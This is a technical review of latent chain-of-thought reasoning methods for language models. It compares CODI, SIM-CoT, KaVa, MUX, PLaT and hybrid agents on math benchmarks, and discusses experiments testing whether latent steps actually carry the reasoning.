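Coconut trains its latent steps only through the text that follows them, and by the end of its curriculum only the answer is left as text. Its successors also learn from written solutions, but use them to give the latent steps more direct targets. This has closed much of the gap with short CoT on grade-school mathematics. GPT-2, the smallest model in these tests, now does better with latent steps than with written ones. At half a billion parameters and above, the best written-CoT models still score higher on GSM8K.

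### Why the final answer is a weak signal

Suppose a worked solution reads "10 ÷ 5 = 2; 2 × 2 = 4; 6 × 4 = 24". A model learning to write this solution gets an error signal at every token, so if it predicts 3 where the solution has 2, training corrects that prediction directly. A model that replaces the solution with six latent steps gets an error signal only at the answer, 24. Backpropagation has to carry that signal through six passes to reach the first latent vector, and the signal doesn't specify that this vector should represent a 2.

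In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to write ordinary CoT in some examples and to answer after six latent steps in others, with the answer as the latent steps' only target. With latent steps, the model scored 24.5% on GSM8K, against 19.1% for a model with no CoT. It could write good solutions but hardly used that skill in its latent steps. Adding one loss term raised the score to 43.7%.

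### CODI: one model as teacher and student

CODI trains a single model on two versions of each problem. As the teacher, the model reads the question and the written solution, then predicts the answer. As the student, it reads the question, runs six latent steps like Coconut's, and predicts the same answer. Both versions end with the words "The answer is:", and the extra loss term makes the student's hidden states at the colon resemble the teacher's:

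- L = α L_teacher + β L_student + γ L_align
- L_align = (1/M) Σₗ |sg(h_teacher,ₗ) − h_student,ₗ|

L_teacher is the prediction loss on the written solution and answer, and L_student is the loss on the answer after the latent steps. M is the number of layers, and h is the hidden state at the colon in layer l. The "sg" (stop gradient) makes this term move the student towards the teacher, not the reverse. α, β and γ are weights.

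The colon is a good place to compare the teacher and student because it is the last position before the answer. In the teacher's version, the colon can attend to every written step, so its hidden states should contain whatever the model needs from those steps. The student has to produce similar hidden states using only its latent steps.

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's solution. If the teacher's input included "6 × 4 = 24", it could copy the 24, and its hidden states would contain the answer but little of the reasoning. Including that step lowered accuracy to 31.7%. With a separate teacher, trained beforehand and then frozen, accuracy was only 27.1%, but it recovered to 42.2% when the student was also trained to write CoT. So the student itself seems to need training on written solutions.

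On GPT-2, CODI nearly matches short CoT on GSM8K, scoring 43.7% against 44.1%, and takes 0.06 seconds per problem instead of 0.17. On Llama 3.2 1B, it is still 2.7 times as fast but six points less accurate. Using more than six latent steps didn't help. Shen and colleagues point out that the first latent step still gets its training signal from six or more steps away, which could become a bigger problem with longer chains.

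### SIM-CoT: decoding every latent step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that latent steps can collapse when they have no targets of their own. As the researchers gave Coconut more latent steps, its accuracy rose at first, then fell to 12.5% in a run with five. The latent vectors in that run were nearly identical, with an average distance between them of 4 instead of the usual 28. They still decoded to numbers, but had lost almost all information about whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide.

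SIM-CoT prevents this by adding a second language model, the decoder, during training. The decoder receives one latent step and has to write out the matching step of the solution:

- L_step = −Σₖ Σⱼ log p(yₖ,ⱼ | zₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ⱼ₋₁)

Here zₖ is the k-th latent step and yₖ,ⱼ is the j-th token of the k-th written step. The decoder doesn't receive the question or the other latent steps, so it can write "2 × 2 = 4" reliably only if the second latent step contains that calculation. The decoder's errors train the latent step directly. The developers discard the decoder after training, so it doesn't slow the finished model.

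Adding this loss to Coconut raised GPT-2's GSM8K score from 36.6% to 44.8%. Adding it to CODI raised the score by only 0.6 points on GPT-2 but by 3.4 points on Llama 3.2 1B. Larger decoders lowered the score. A one-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 56.1% with a decoder of the same size and 50.0% with an eight-billion-parameter decoder.

### KaVa: matching a compressed cache

For each token, a transformer caches a key and a value in every layer and attention head. The model compares later positions with these keys to determine where to attend, and reads the values there. *KaVa* (Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues, 2025) trains latent steps to produce a cache like that of a written solution.

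The two caches usually differ in length, so KaVa shortens the teacher's. In each layer and head, it keeps as many entries as there are latent steps, favouring entries that the answer attends to strongly and that don't duplicate others. The added loss is the distance between the two caches:

- L_cache = (1/2M) (‖sg(K_teacher) − K_student‖ + ‖sg(V_teacher) − V_student‖)

K and V are the keys and values, and M is now the number of latent steps. KaVa uses this alongside CODI's loss. Different attention heads may keep entries from different words, so a latent step no longer corresponds to any particular part of the text.

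KaVa uses 24 latent vectors, which it updates together in three passes, as PonderLM-2 does with its extra vectors. Equation-only solutions average about 25 tokens, so on those the cache barely shrinks, and most of the saving comes from running three passes instead of about 25 sequential ones. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, KaVa scored 46.9% on GSM8K, compared with 37.5% for CODI and 50.6% for written CoT.

### MUX: several tokens in one target

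*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent step a target that covers a whole written step, without using a second language model. The target is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, in which each token's share depends on its position in the written step. By default, each position gets 0.9 times the weight of the one before.

For the step "3 + 3 = 6", the five positions get weights of 0.24, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 and 0.16. The weights for the two 3s add up to 0.44. No other combination of positions gives that total, so the 3s must be first and third. If the weights were equal, the total for the 3s would be 0.40 wherever they were, and the target would not preserve the order.

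The model's output layer converts the latent vector zᵢ into probabilities, and training brings these closer to the target:

- L_local = average over i of KL(targetᵢ ‖ softmax(W zᵢ / τ))

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, W is the output layer and τ is a temperature. MUX adds this term to the answer loss and a version of CODI's alignment loss.

MUX's simpler target seems to work better than SIM-CoT's decoder. Without alignment loss, MUX scored 48.7% on Llama 3.2 1B and SIM-CoT scored 31.6%. Preserving token order matters less than the MUX paper's theory might suggest, since weighting the tokens equally, which discards their order, still gave 54.2%, compared with 57.2% for the default weights. A model can usually guess the order in equations this regular.

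### Results by model size

All the models in the table were trained on GSM8K-Aug with equation-only solutions. GSM8K is the in-distribution test. GSM-Hard has the same problems with larger numbers, SVAMP has simple problems with varied wording, and MultiArith has problems that need at least two operations. Scores are percentages.

Bold scores are higher than every short-CoT score for the same model and test. Scores with an asterisk are higher than only the weaker of two short-CoT baselines. Step counts exclude the answer and marker tokens.

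| Model and method | Steps | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | SVAMP | MultiArith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GPT-2 (0.1 billion)** | | | | | |
| Short CoT, Shen and colleagues | 25 | 44.1 | 9.8 | 41.8 | 90.7 |
| Short CoT, Wei and colleagues | 25 | 42.7 | 9.0 | 41.6 | 85.0 |
| CODI | 6 | 43.7* | **9.9** | **42.9** | **92.8** |
| SIM-CoT, added to Coconut | 10 | **44.8** | 9.3* | 40.7 | **90.8** |
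| MUX | 6 | **48.1** | **10.6** | **45.0** | **93.0** |
| **Qwen2.5 0.5B** | | | | | |
| Short CoT, Kuzina and colleagues | about 25 | 50.6 | 12.6 | 54.3 | – |
| KaVa | 24 in 3 passes | 46.9 | 10.8 | 50.6 | – |
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | | |
| Short CoT, Shen and colleagues | 25 | 61.6 | 15.6 | 66.7 | 99.3 |
| Short CoT, Wei and colleagues | 24 | 58.4 | 13.9 | 65.7 | 96.7 |
| CODI | 6 | 55.6 | 12.8 | 61.1 | 96.1 |
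| SIM-CoT, added to CODI | 12 | 56.1 | 12.7 | 61.5 | 96.2 |
| KaVa | 24 in 3 passes | 56.5 | 12.7 | 58.9 | – |
| MUX | 6 | 56.7 | 13.0 | 63.6 | 98.5* |
| **Llama 3.2 3B** | | | | | |
| Short CoT, Kuzina and colleagues | about 25 | 73.2 | 21.6 | 78.0 | – |
| Short CoT, Wei and colleagues | 27 | 71.5 | 17.0 | 71.0 | 98.3 |
| CODI | 6 | 60.8 | 14.3 | 73.3* | **98.7** |
| SIM-CoT, added to CODI | 6 | 62.3 | 14.6 | 74.9* | **98.8** |
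| KaVa | 24 in 3 passes | 65.7 | 15.2 | 72.7* | – |
| MUX | 6 | 65.0 | 15.2 | 77.1* | **100.0** |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| Short CoT, Wei and colleagues | 26 | 71.7 | 16.5 | 73.1 | 98.3 |
| CODI | 6 | 61.1 | 15.5 | **78.1** | **99.5** |
| SIM-CoT, added to CODI | 6 | 64.1 | 16.3 | **79.4** | **100.0** |
| MUX | 6 | 68.1 | **17.1** | **80.1** | **100.0** |

MUX has the strongest claim to beat short CoT, based on its results with GPT-2. It scores four points higher than short CoT on GSM8K with about a quarter of the steps, and its score varied by only 0.3 points across three training runs. Wei and colleagues report that SIM-CoT beats short CoT by 2.1 points on the same model, but the lead falls to 0.7 points against Shen and colleagues' better-trained baseline.

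Neither GSM8K claim holds at 1 billion parameters, the next size tested for these two methods. Even a version of MUX that uses 24 vectors in three passes scores only 58.0% at that size, 3.6 points below the better CoT baseline. At 3 billion parameters, the best latent method is 7.5 points behind.

The claims reappear on SVAMP and MultiArith at 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the baselines there look weak. Kuzina and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter CoT model scores 78.0% on SVAMP, higher than every latent method at that size and almost five points higher than the 8-billion-parameter CoT baseline. It also scores 21.6% on GSM-Hard, higher than any latent method even at 8 billion parameters. Differences between base models could explain some of this, but the 8-billion-parameter baseline is probably undertrained, because it barely improves on the 3-billion one.

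The tests are also easy. SVAMP problems need only 1.2 steps on average, and the difference between 98.3% and 100% on MultiArith is ten problems out of 600. At these two sizes, Suleymanzade and colleagues ran MUX once and copied the CoT scores from Wei and colleagues.

On Llama 3.2 1B, KaVa and MUX also beat written CoT when all are trained on GSM8K-Aug-NL, a version of the training data with solutions in full sentences, but they score below CoT trained on bare equations. KaVa scored 55.7% and the 24-vector version of MUX scored 57.2%, compared with 53.2% for the sentence-trained CoT model. CoT trained on equations scored 61.6% and took about 25 tokens instead of 69, so a developer who wanted short, accurate solutions would train on the equations. At 3 billion parameters, KaVa scores 8.4 points below even the sentence-trained CoT model.

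MUX also beat written CoT on two search puzzles. In one, the model must put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list to get the smallest non-negative total. MUX scored 99.6% and written CoT scored 84.6%. In the other, the model must determine whether a row of cards can make 24. MUX scored 88.7% and written CoT scored 84.3%. Each latent step could represent many partial totals at once but, as with ProsQA, the comparison doesn't include a CoT model with enough room to write out the alternatives.

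### Latent Thoughts Tuning: adding latent steps to written ones

Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, keep the written reasoning and insert latent steps where the model is unsure of its next word. Each latent step mixes a hidden state h with a soft token:

- z = α h + (1 − α) Σₖ pₖ eₖ

The soft token keeps z closer to the model's usual inputs, while h adds context that the word probabilities leave out.

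This method keeps its lead over written CoT as models grow. Averaged over GSM8K and three similar tests, it scores 36.4%, 52.4% and 70.3% at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 29.9%, 50.5% and 61.7% for written CoT. Coconut drops to 41.5% at 8 billion. At that size, this method's accuracy falls by 23.5 points when the latent steps use only hidden states instead of the mixture. Replacing the latent steps with pause tokens gives 61.6%, almost the same as written CoT, so extra positions alone probably don't explain the gain.

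The CoT baseline is much weaker than those in the table, though. Liu and colleagues trained on GSM8K's original 7,473 problems instead of the 385,000 in GSM8K-Aug. Their 8-billion-parameter CoT model scores 49.5% on GSM8K, and adding latent steps raises this to 58.5%. Wei and colleagues' CoT model of the same size reaches 71.7% without latent steps. The method may be useful when training data is scarce, but it hasn't been shown to improve a well-trained CoT model.

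### Planning: more solvable problems, fewer correct first answers

*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, January 2026) introduces PLaT, a method that trains two models. The planner produces a chain of vectors, and the decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of the solution. The decoder's text never goes back into the planner. The chain continues until the decoder has written an answer, so its length can vary with the problem.

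The planner always produces the same chain for the same question, but the decoder can sample different text from it. All the GSM8K scores in the table, including pass@1, come from sampling at a high temperature of 0.9.

| Method | Llama 1B, pass@1 | Llama 1B, pass@128 | Llama 3B, pass@1 | Llama 3B, pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short CoT | 50.0 | 93.2 | 58.9 | 96.7 |
| CODI | 54.6 | 72.4 | 57.2 | 83.2 |
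| PLaT | 36.2 | 80.6 | 39.9 | 84.8 |

At one billion parameters, PLaT scores eight points higher than CODI at pass@128 but 18 points lower at pass@1. At three billion, it scores only 1.6 points higher at pass@128 and still 17 points lower at pass@1. The pass@128 gain is useful only if something else can pick the correct answer out of 128 samples, and some of it may come from lucky guesses, since many of the answers are small whole numbers. Short CoT beats PLaT on both measures at every size tested.

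CODI probably beats short CoT at one billion parameters because of the sampling temperature. A model that writes out its solution samples about 25 tokens, and a bad choice at any of them can spoil the answer, while CODI samples only the answer. At a temperature of 0.1, Shen and colleagues' CoT model scored 61.6%.

Wang and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a long-CoT comparison in this group of papers. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on the long mathematical solutions in OpenR1-Math and tested it on MATH-500:

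| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written CoT | 16.2 | 77.7 |
| CODI | 7.7 | 38.7 |
| Coconut | 5.2 | 27.6 |
| PLaT, 16 tokens per vector | 2.5 | 44.8 |

With the same base model and temperature, CODI was more accurate than written CoT on GSM8K but less than half as accurate on MATH-500. Even in the MATH-500 comparison, the written baseline learned only by imitating long solutions, without reinforcement learning.

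None of the papers on CODI, SIM-CoT, KaVa, MUX and Latent Thoughts Tuning includes a long-CoT baseline. The highest GSM8K score for a latent method in the main table is 68.1%, from an 8-billion-parameter model. Cai and colleagues' plain 4.2-billion-parameter model, which is newer and writes out long reasoning, scores above 90%.

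## Tests of whether latent steps do the reasoning

A model can run six latent steps and then give a right answer that doesn't depend on them. When it writes the answer, it can still attend to the question and use all its layers, and its training may have taught it to solve the problem within those layers. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all learn from written solutions, which the usual no-CoT baseline never sees.

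Researchers test whether latent steps do the reasoning by removing them, swapping them between problems or adding noise to them, then checking whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer didn't depend on them. If it does, the steps may have held information needed for the answer, or the interference may simply have disrupted the model. Researchers also decode latent steps into words, which can show that an intermediate result is present but not that the model uses it.

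### Answers without the latent steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut and CODI, using six latent steps. They forced each model to answer after zero to five steps and recorded when its answer stopped changing. For written CoT, they cut the solution off between steps. The table gives the average percentage of the reasoning that a model needed before it settled on its final answer, right or wrong.

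| Model | Test | Written CoT | Coconut | CODI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | GSM8K | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | ProntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | ProntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the two logic tests, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with or without latent steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues got a similar result on ProsQA, where removing Coconut's latent steps lowered the scores of four fine-tuned models by at most one point.

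ProntoQA may not require logic either. If Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus, a model can follow the category that leads to more other categories, which is also the one mentioned more often in the text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this rule solves every puzzle in the set, but they did not show that the models use it.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent step with its average over many problems, which removes anything specific to the problem being solved. This changed accuracy on the logic tests by at most 0.2 points but lowered it for every model on GSM8K. The middle column below shows the normal score minus the reported drop.

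| Method and model | Normal latent steps | Averaged latent steps | Separate no-CoT model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1 | 7.1 | 16.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 35.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 56.0 | 31.0 | 30.1 |

On Llama, both methods' scores drop to about the no-CoT level, so the content of the latent steps seems to add about 6 points to Coconut's score and 25 to CODI's. On GPT-2, the scores fall well below that level, which suggests that the averages also disrupted the model. CODI's GSM8K scores, which are close to those of short CoT, therefore depend on its latent steps.

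### One model with three ways to answer

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer immediately, after latent steps, or after written CoT, depending on a marker in the input. All three modes share the same weights and training data, so the mode that answers immediately also benefits from the written solutions.

| Method and model | GSM8K: at once | GSM8K: latent | GSM8K: written | ProsQA: at once | ProsQA: latent | ProsQA: written |
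| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 88.2 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 72.6 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 94.8 |

Coconut beat written CoT most clearly on ProsQA. In this experiment, answering immediately also beats written CoT there, by 1.4 to 7.2 points, and the latent steps add almost nothing. Coconut's lead is therefore real, but a model trained on the solutions can get it without any reasoning steps. Coconut's pause-token control had already suggested this.

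On GSM8K, latent steps clearly help only CODI on GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that they lowered the score of CODI on Llama 3.2 1B by 2.4 points, while the earlier experiment on which they based theirs found a gain of 4.9 points. Both figures are far below the 24.7-point gap between CODI and a separately trained no-CoT model in the original CODI results.

Learning three modes at once lowered the score of CODI's latent mode on Llama from 56.0% with the usual training to 33.7%. The no-CoT mode had the same written solutions but reaches only 36.1%, so the scores don't support attributing most of CODI's improvement to seeing those solutions. About 20 points of CODI's usual score remain unexplained, and the averaging test suggests that the latent steps account for most of them.

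### Swapped and corrupted steps

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU and gave each question the reasoning the model had produced for a different question. With written CoT, accuracy fell from 63–75% to 24–43%. With Coconut, accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points, and only 8 to 23% of answers changed.

The models had learned latent reasoning only on ProntoQA, where the steps are unnecessary, and MMLU tests knowledge more than calculation. The result is good evidence that this training didn't produce a general ability to reason in latent steps, but it is little help in judging Coconut's scores on mathematics.

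*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, by a team led from Amazon, tested how much models depend on their latent steps by adding noise roughly 100 times as large as the latent vectors themselves. It also compared methods by how closely training controls each step. Coconut and CODI have weak supervision, because their training signal comes mainly from the text or answer that follows. SIM-CoT has strong supervision, since a decoder must recover each written step from its latent step. So does CoLaR, which trains each latent step to match an average over several consecutive tokens of the written solution, five in these tests. These are the results on Llama 3.2 1B:

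| Method | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, with noise | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written CoT | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

With noise added, written CoT scored 0.4% on ProsQA, far below the roughly 50% that a model without its reasoning could get by guessing. The noise therefore stopped the model from producing a usable answer, so the drop is not a fair measure of how much written CoT depends on its steps. The latent models' high scores are easier to interpret, because a model that still answers correctly can't have needed the corrupted information.

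On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI keep about half their accuracy, while the strongly supervised methods keep less than a fifth. This fits the idea that training each step directly discourages shortcuts that bypass the latent steps. But the difference disappears on GPT-2, where all four methods keep only 11 to 20% of their GSM8K accuracy. SIM-CoT also barely needs its latent steps on ProsQA, so strong supervision doesn't prevent shortcuts when the model can already solve the task without those steps.

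Latent steps can be just as dispensable in models that process images. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that setting these steps to zero barely affected accuracy.

### Do the steps hold several solutions?

Coconut's developers suggested that a latent vector could keep several lines of reasoning open, as in breadth-first search. The Amazon-led team tested this with Coconut on GPT-2, using GSM8K because the model depends on its latent steps there. The model took one to five latent steps and then finished the solution in words by random sampling, 100 times per problem. For comparison, a model wrote the same number of opening steps in words, always choosing the most likely ones, and then sampled the rest.

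The test first required a change to Coconut's training, because the original model tended to answer immediately instead of writing the remaining steps. Continuing to train on examples from earlier curriculum stages fixed this and raised Coconut's normal GSM8K score from 34.1% to 41.1%.

| Opening steps | Distinct final answers, latent | Distinct final answers, written | Pass@100, latent | Pass@100, written | Majority vote, latent | Majority vote, written |
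| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.4 | 9.3 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 | 40.0 | 42.7 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.4 | 69.1 | 44.1 | 39.4 | 43.6 |

The latent model produces a wider range of answers, and the right one is more often among them. But the number of distinct answers falls as the model takes more steps, whereas breadth-first search should add candidates as it goes deeper. The team concludes that the model drops some candidates. Its majority-vote accuracy is no better than written CoT's after one step and about four points worse after five. As with PLaT, the extra variety is useful only if something else can pick out the correct answer.

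The variety is weak evidence that the model holds several solutions at once. It may only reflect uncertainty about a number, and grade-school problems rarely branch as search puzzles do. The written baseline can also vary less because its opening steps are fixed.

The team describes a trade-off in which strong supervision reduces shortcuts but allows fewer candidate solutions. The evidence for fewer candidates comes largely from CoLaR, which averaged 3.2 distinct answers on GPT-2, while the other methods averaged 13 to 16. But CoLaR is also by far the least accurate of the four, and SIM-CoT produced more distinct answers than the weakly supervised CODI on both base models. The methods differ in other ways too, so isolating the effect of supervision would require varying it within one method.

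### Intermediate results in the latent steps

In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the logit lens to Coconut's latent steps on GPT-2, they found 30 as the top result at one step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end. A normal written solution has the same results: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

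They searched for such solutions automatically across the GSM8K test set, using the ten most likely tokens at each latent step. A solution counted as found if every number appeared before the result that depended on it. For correct answers, the search found a complete solution 93% of the time with Coconut on GPT-2 and 65 to 71% of the time with the other three models. In this search, starting numbers could come from the question. When they could not, the rates were 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and 8 to 17% for the others, because most of the models store results but not the numbers that went into them.

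The search was fairly selective. For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for five solutions to unrelated problems, and found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time. When a model answered incorrectly, the search found a valid solution in 24 to 36% of cases, usually alongside a stronger wrong one.

A second method, which needs no written solution, is to guess which calculation a latent step contains, change a number in the question and check whether the decoded result changes to match. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and a CODI latent step decodes to 17. When Ali has 23 medals, the same step decodes to 18. On 460 suitable problems, 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 had a solution in which every calculation passed at least one of three checks, and 67% had one in which every calculation passed all three.

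These checks show that the latent steps follow the question, but the model could still get its answer by another route. The earlier CODI experiment provides more direct evidence. On three-step problems, the third latent vector held the first intermediate result and the fifth held the second. Replacing either vector with an average from other problems did not reduce accuracy if those problems had the same intermediate result, but did if they had a different one. So CODI uses these intermediate results, at least on short arithmetic problems built from templates.

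In these cases, latent reasoning looks like compressed written CoT. That would explain why CODI can match short CoT with fewer steps, but there is no obvious reason why it would make CODI more accurate. The resemblance may come from training on written solutions, and models that learn latent reasoning another way could be harder to decode.

### How many steps CODI can chain together

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small three-layer CODI model with six latent steps on a task in which each result depends on the one before. The model starts with the first input. At each step it must multiply its current number by the next input, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 7, 9 and 4, it should start at 7, then get 14 (the remainder from 7 × 9 + 1 = 64) and then 7 (the remainder from 14 × 4 + 1 = 57).

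On problems like this one, with two calculations, the latent steps contain the intermediate result, 14. The answer position reads the last input, 4, directly from the question and combines it with the 14. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the latent steps and their markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%.

They also gave the model a wrong second input and then restored individual hidden states from the correct run. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80% of the answers, and restoring the second in the earlier layers recovered about 70%. Restoring any later step recovered none, so the model seems to finish the work that matters by the second latent step.

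In problems that take three calculations, both intermediate results appear in the latent steps. In problems that take four or more, even as many as 31, usually only the last one or two intermediate results appear. Using up to 20 latent steps instead of six didn't reliably lengthen the chain of intermediate results.

This can work because the task often destroys information. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 gives only five possible results, so ten different starting numbers lead to each one. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge starting numbers like this. The chance that none of the last four inputs does so is about 3%, and the more numbers merge, the less the early inputs affect the answer. When Liang and Pan used a prime number such as 41 instead of 50, no input merged any numbers, accuracy dropped sharply, and the intermediate results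 disappeared from the latent steps.

Six latent steps give this model much more serial depth, but it seems to use it for only two or three dependent calculations. The model is very small, so larger ones may not have this limit. But Dilgren and Wiegreffe saw a similar decline on word problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could decode 99% of two-step solutions but only 38% of five-step ones, although the logit lens may miss more in longer solutions.

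### Comparing latent steps with the text they replace

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, proposed a way to judge latent steps without looking at the accuracy of the answers. They define four properties that a latent representation should have:

- Causality: putting it in place of the written reasoning leaves the model's predictions for the following text unchanged.
- Minimality: it keeps what the output needs and discards the rest of the input.
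- Separability: outputs with different meanings have distinguishable representations.
- Stability: rewording the output doesn't change the representation, which also preserves the model's uncertainty between different answers.

The first property is the closest to the tests above. Its measure is

- R = 1 − KL(latent) / KL(nothing)

where KL is how far the model's predictions move when the latent representation, or nothing, replaces the written text. If removing the text moves the predictions by 2.0 and the latent representation reduces this to 0.5, then R is 0.75, so the representation has recovered three-quarters of the text's effect.

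Seddik and Fard tested three methods that need no training and three trained on GSM8K for four properties. The untrained methods had none of them. This is consistent with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that replacing a single soft token in QwQ-32B with its most likely word barely changed the hidden states. The trained methods generally came closer to replacing the text, but none had all four properties.

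This standard is demanding because a latent step could do useful reasoning by a different method from the written one and still score badly on causality. Failing the audit is therefore evidence against the claim that latent steps contain the written reasoning in another form, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

### Easy tasks and unnecessary words

Models may ignore their latent steps on ProsQA and ProntoQA because these tasks are easy, and there is good evidence for this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a simplified ProsQA, and these did need their latent steps. Without them, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 95.2% to 53.0% in an eight-layer one. Since 13.8% is well below guessing, removing the steps must also have disrupted the output. A pretrained model probably has enough capacity to find the answer while it reads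 the question.

But this reply also undermines Coconut's best result, which was beating written CoT on ProsQA. If a model can solve ProsQA without intermediate steps, that result shows only that written CoT did badly on a task that didn't require it.

Written CoT steps can be unnecessary too. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CoT models needed only about half their written steps on ProntoQA, and in the three-mode experiment, writing out the steps lowered accuracy on ProsQA. On GSM8K, however, the CoT models needed more than 90% of their steps, while the latent models needed 23 to 69%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think this underuse may partly explain why latent models don't consistently beat written CoT.

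Neither they nor the Amazon-led team tested MUX, which has the strongest claim to beating short CoT on GSM8K. Its four-point lead on GPT-2 could come from better use of its latent steps or from how training changed the rest of the model. Running MUX with averaged latent steps would be a simple first test of these explanations.

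## Hybrid Reasoning Agents: alternating latent and written steps

Coconut and most of its successors run one block of latent steps and then write an answer. A model that searches the web or runs code can't work that way, because it has to write each query as text and read the result before continuing. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to alternate between latent steps for routine reasoning and text for tool calls and important conclusions. They report that their system, HybridAgent, is more accurate and uses less compute than models that reason only in text. They gave their text baselines the same training data and reinforcement learning, which few papers on latent reasoning do.

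### Entering and leaving latent mode

In text mode, HybridAgent works like any other language model. When it samples a special marker, it switches to latent mode and feeds its final hidden state back as the next input. Coconut does this too, but HybridAgent first passes the vector through a small added network called HybridLink:

- e_next = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

Here h is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a standard nonlinear function. HybridLink makes h more like a word embedding and adds roughly 10 million parameters to a 4-billion-parameter model. A 14-billion-parameter version trained to feed h back unchanged scored 71.4% on MATH-500 instead of 88.2%.

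The software decides when latent mode ends, because the model samples no words in that mode and so can't write a closing marker. It compares each latent vector with every embedding in the vocabulary, and ends latent mode when the closest embedding is that of the closing marker. Each latent passage must last between 16 and 256 steps. The attention cache keeps latent steps, text and tool results together, so the model can still use its earlier latent steps after a search.

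Listing the word closest to each latent vector also gives a rough transcript. In one published example involving Wien's displacement law, the transcript of the latent passage reads "William's distance law".

### One task with a search and a calculation

GAIA is a set of questions that usually require web searches and several steps of reasoning. One of them starts with a gallon of honey and a gallon of mayonnaise, and asks how many cups of honey someone must remove before the honey weighs less than the mayonnaise. The paper's published solution runs as follows, slightly shortened:

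| Mode | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Text | The containers weigh the same, so only the contents matter |
| Latent | The next step is to find both densities; mass is density times volume |
| Text and tool | Search for the densities of honey and mayonnaise |
| Text | Use 1.42 g/mL for honey and 0.91 g/mL for mayonnaise |
| Latent | Convert gallons and cups to millilitres; the honey weighs 5,375 g |
| Text | The honey weighs 5,375 g and the mayonnaise 3,445 g |
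| Latent | A cup of honey weighs 336 g, so the number of cups must exceed 5.746 |
| Text and tool | Repeat that condition, then check in Python that five cups are too few and six are enough |
| Text | Answer: 6 |

The latent passages do part of the calculation here, but the text then repeats their main results.

### Supervised training

Zou and colleagues started with 54,000 written solutions that use tools. Other language models labelled each step as latent or text, keeping tool calls and key decisions in text. The researchers also favoured latent mode for steps where the base model's next-word predictions had low entropy, meaning low uncertainty. Finally, another model read each solution with the latent steps hidden and restored to text any that a reader would need.

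This process adds markers but leaves the wording unchanged, so an 80-token passage becomes about 80 latent steps. CODI instead replaces an average of 25 written tokens with six latent steps.

The supervised stage, HybridSFT, then trains the model in three rounds:

- The model learns to write the solutions with their markers, as ordinary text.
- The model's weights stay fixed while HybridLink learns to turn each hidden state in a latent passage into the embedding of the next word in the original solution.
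- The model reads each solution twice. The first reading uses the real words and produces a vector for each latent position. The second uses those vectors in place of the words, and training updates both the model and HybridLink.

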